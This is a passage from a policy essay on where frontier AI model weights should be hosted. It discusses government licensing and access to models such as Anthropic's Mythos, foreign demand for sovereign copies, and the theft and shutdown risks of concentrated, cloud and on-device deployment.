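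The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because the government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days later. An official said in early August that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the administration had not published it by mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly give one party's committee early access to a model and refuse the other's.

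The National Security Agency has an especially large role. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria.

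Few of these critics oppose government control altogether. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, provided the restriction is disclosed and courts can review it. According to the law professor Rozenshtein, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued for a government power to block unacceptably risky models, with protection against political favouritism.

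These reforms would limit the abuse of power without adding copies of the weights, but they depend on courts and legislatures that can make a government obey. Keeping copies in several countries is a cruder check that would still work if those institutions failed, though it would also give thieves more targets.

### Countries and customers that want their own copies

The June order gave foreign governments a practical reason to want AI they control. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos earlier that month, after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost that access within days. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some governments doubted they could depend on American AI. Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's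 latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) reported that some 46 countries were already putting public money into about 135 national AI projects.

Poorer countries have a related complaint about fairness. In a foreword to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for "responsible openness" of AI models and fair access to computing power.

Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, replies that no country, not even the United States or China, can build advanced AI entirely alone. He favours partnerships in which countries manage their dependence on one another. This is sensible, but countries can rely on a promise of access only if they trust the government that can cancel it. Supporters of concentration would probably have to offer other countries some say over the guarded sites, or those countries will build their own models or download open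 ones.

American agencies want their own copies too. In June 2026 Palantir introduced a product that runs Nvidia's open Nemotron models on networks isolated from the internet. Agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*. If an open model is good enough for the work, this gives agencies the control they want without creating another copy of a closed model.

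### Open models and the point of secrecy

Experts at Chatham House argue that tighter restrictions on valuable technology will not fully prevent its spread. They also argue that restricting a model just before its release does nothing to slow the development of the next one.

Open models support the first point because they are only months behind, so two guarded sites can't keep an ability secret for long. But the delay is still valuable if defenders use it. Willison, who was not among the partners with access to Mythos Preview, accepted that giving trusted teams extra time was "a reasonable trade-off" (Willison).

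The objection narrows the case for concentration, which is strongest for the newest and most dangerous models and weakens as open models catch up. A developer could therefore run a new model at two sites at first and add more later. The guarded buildings take years to prepare and any one model needs them for perhaps half a year, but the developer can reuse them for each new model.

### One model in three deployments

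Suppose a developer has a two-terabyte model and can run it at two of its own guarded sites or in fifty rented cloud regions. The developer can also train a much smaller version on the large model's answers and put that on ten million devices.

| | Two guarded sites | Fifty cloud regions | Ten million devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest loss | The service stops | A stranger uses stolen access keys | Somebody extracts the small model |
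| How far it spreads | To half of the users or all of them | To whatever the keys open | To anyone who gets the file |
| Can the owner undo it? | Yes, usually within days or weeks | Yes, except for data already taken | No |
| Gravest loss | A state steals the weights or seizes both sites | A thief takes the weights from the weakest region | An attacker takes over the update channel |

In the cloud regions, keys are more likely to be stolen than weights, because there are already public examples, such as the contractors who queried Mythos Preview. There is still no confirmed theft of a leading laboratory's best weights, but a thief would need to succeed in only one region to get them.

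Extraction from the devices is almost certain. If one in a thousand of the ten million devices is lost each year, that is 10,000 devices, and if one in a thousand finders tries to read the weights, there will be ten attempts a year. The owner can't undo a successful extraction, but it exposes only the small model's weights, which are usually worth much less than the large model's. The owner should worry more about the update channel, because it reaches every device. If the owner regained control of the channel after an attack, it could repair most of the devices with a clean update, but it couldn't undo the harm they had already done.

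The three deployments therefore call for different precautions. A developer with two sites should pay for spare capacity and seek legal limits on who can order a shutdown. One with fifty regions should look for the weakest region, and one with millions of devices should split and stage its updates. However, none of these precautions makes ten million copies of the small model safe if the model itself has dangerous abilities.

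### What developers and governments have done

Developers have restricted who may use their most capable models more than where they keep the weights. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, but later extended access to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is still available only to vetted organisations, but it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use with extra safeguards. As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the restriction does not reduce the number of copies a thief could take.

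OpenAI also gives only vetted users unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On June 26, 2026, it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* argues against making such a process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. The government approved a broad launch less than two weeks later.

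Government use does not always require a new site. Agencies got GPT-5.6 in August through a hosted service that the federal cloud-security programme had already authorised (Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). For secret work, CoreWeave and Leidos plan to run an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for classified information (Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Such data centres are probably among the better places to protect weights from theft, but they are among the worst for international inspection, which is why Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres next to sensitive military facilities.

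The US government has tried both to limit and to promote the spread of American AI abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the unpublished weights of the largest models to most countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule, just before companies were due to comply. In July 2025 the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* made it national policy to sell complete packages of American AI abroad. OpenAI's international programme, which works with the US government, includes data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Norway.

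The June 2026 ban cut off foreign users, including close allies, while the administration was loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the ban "baffling". When the government first eased the ban, the commerce secretary's letter listed the organisations that no longer needed a licence (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The list determined who could use Mythos 5, which is a separate question from whether a data centre abroad could protect the model's weights.

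### Where security and profit agree

Keeping weights on servers the developer controls makes theft harder. It also benefits the developer commercially, by letting it charge for every use and watch for imitators. A company's security argument for closed weights may be correct, but the company would have a commercial reason to make it even if it were wrong.

Restricted release can serve both purposes too. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) suspected that Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview partly because it was extremely expensive to run. Cost may have played some part in April, but it can't explain why Anthropic still restricts Mythos 5.2 while selling the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2.

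Security favours fewer sites, but developers have commercial reasons to add more. Each new cloud region brings customers and scarce chips, and each sale to a foreign government or a company with its own data centre brings revenue. Isolated networks and idle spare capacity cost money and attract few buyers. A developer that limits its sites will also lose business to competitors that don't, so concentration is unlikely to last unless governments pay for it or require it of all developers.
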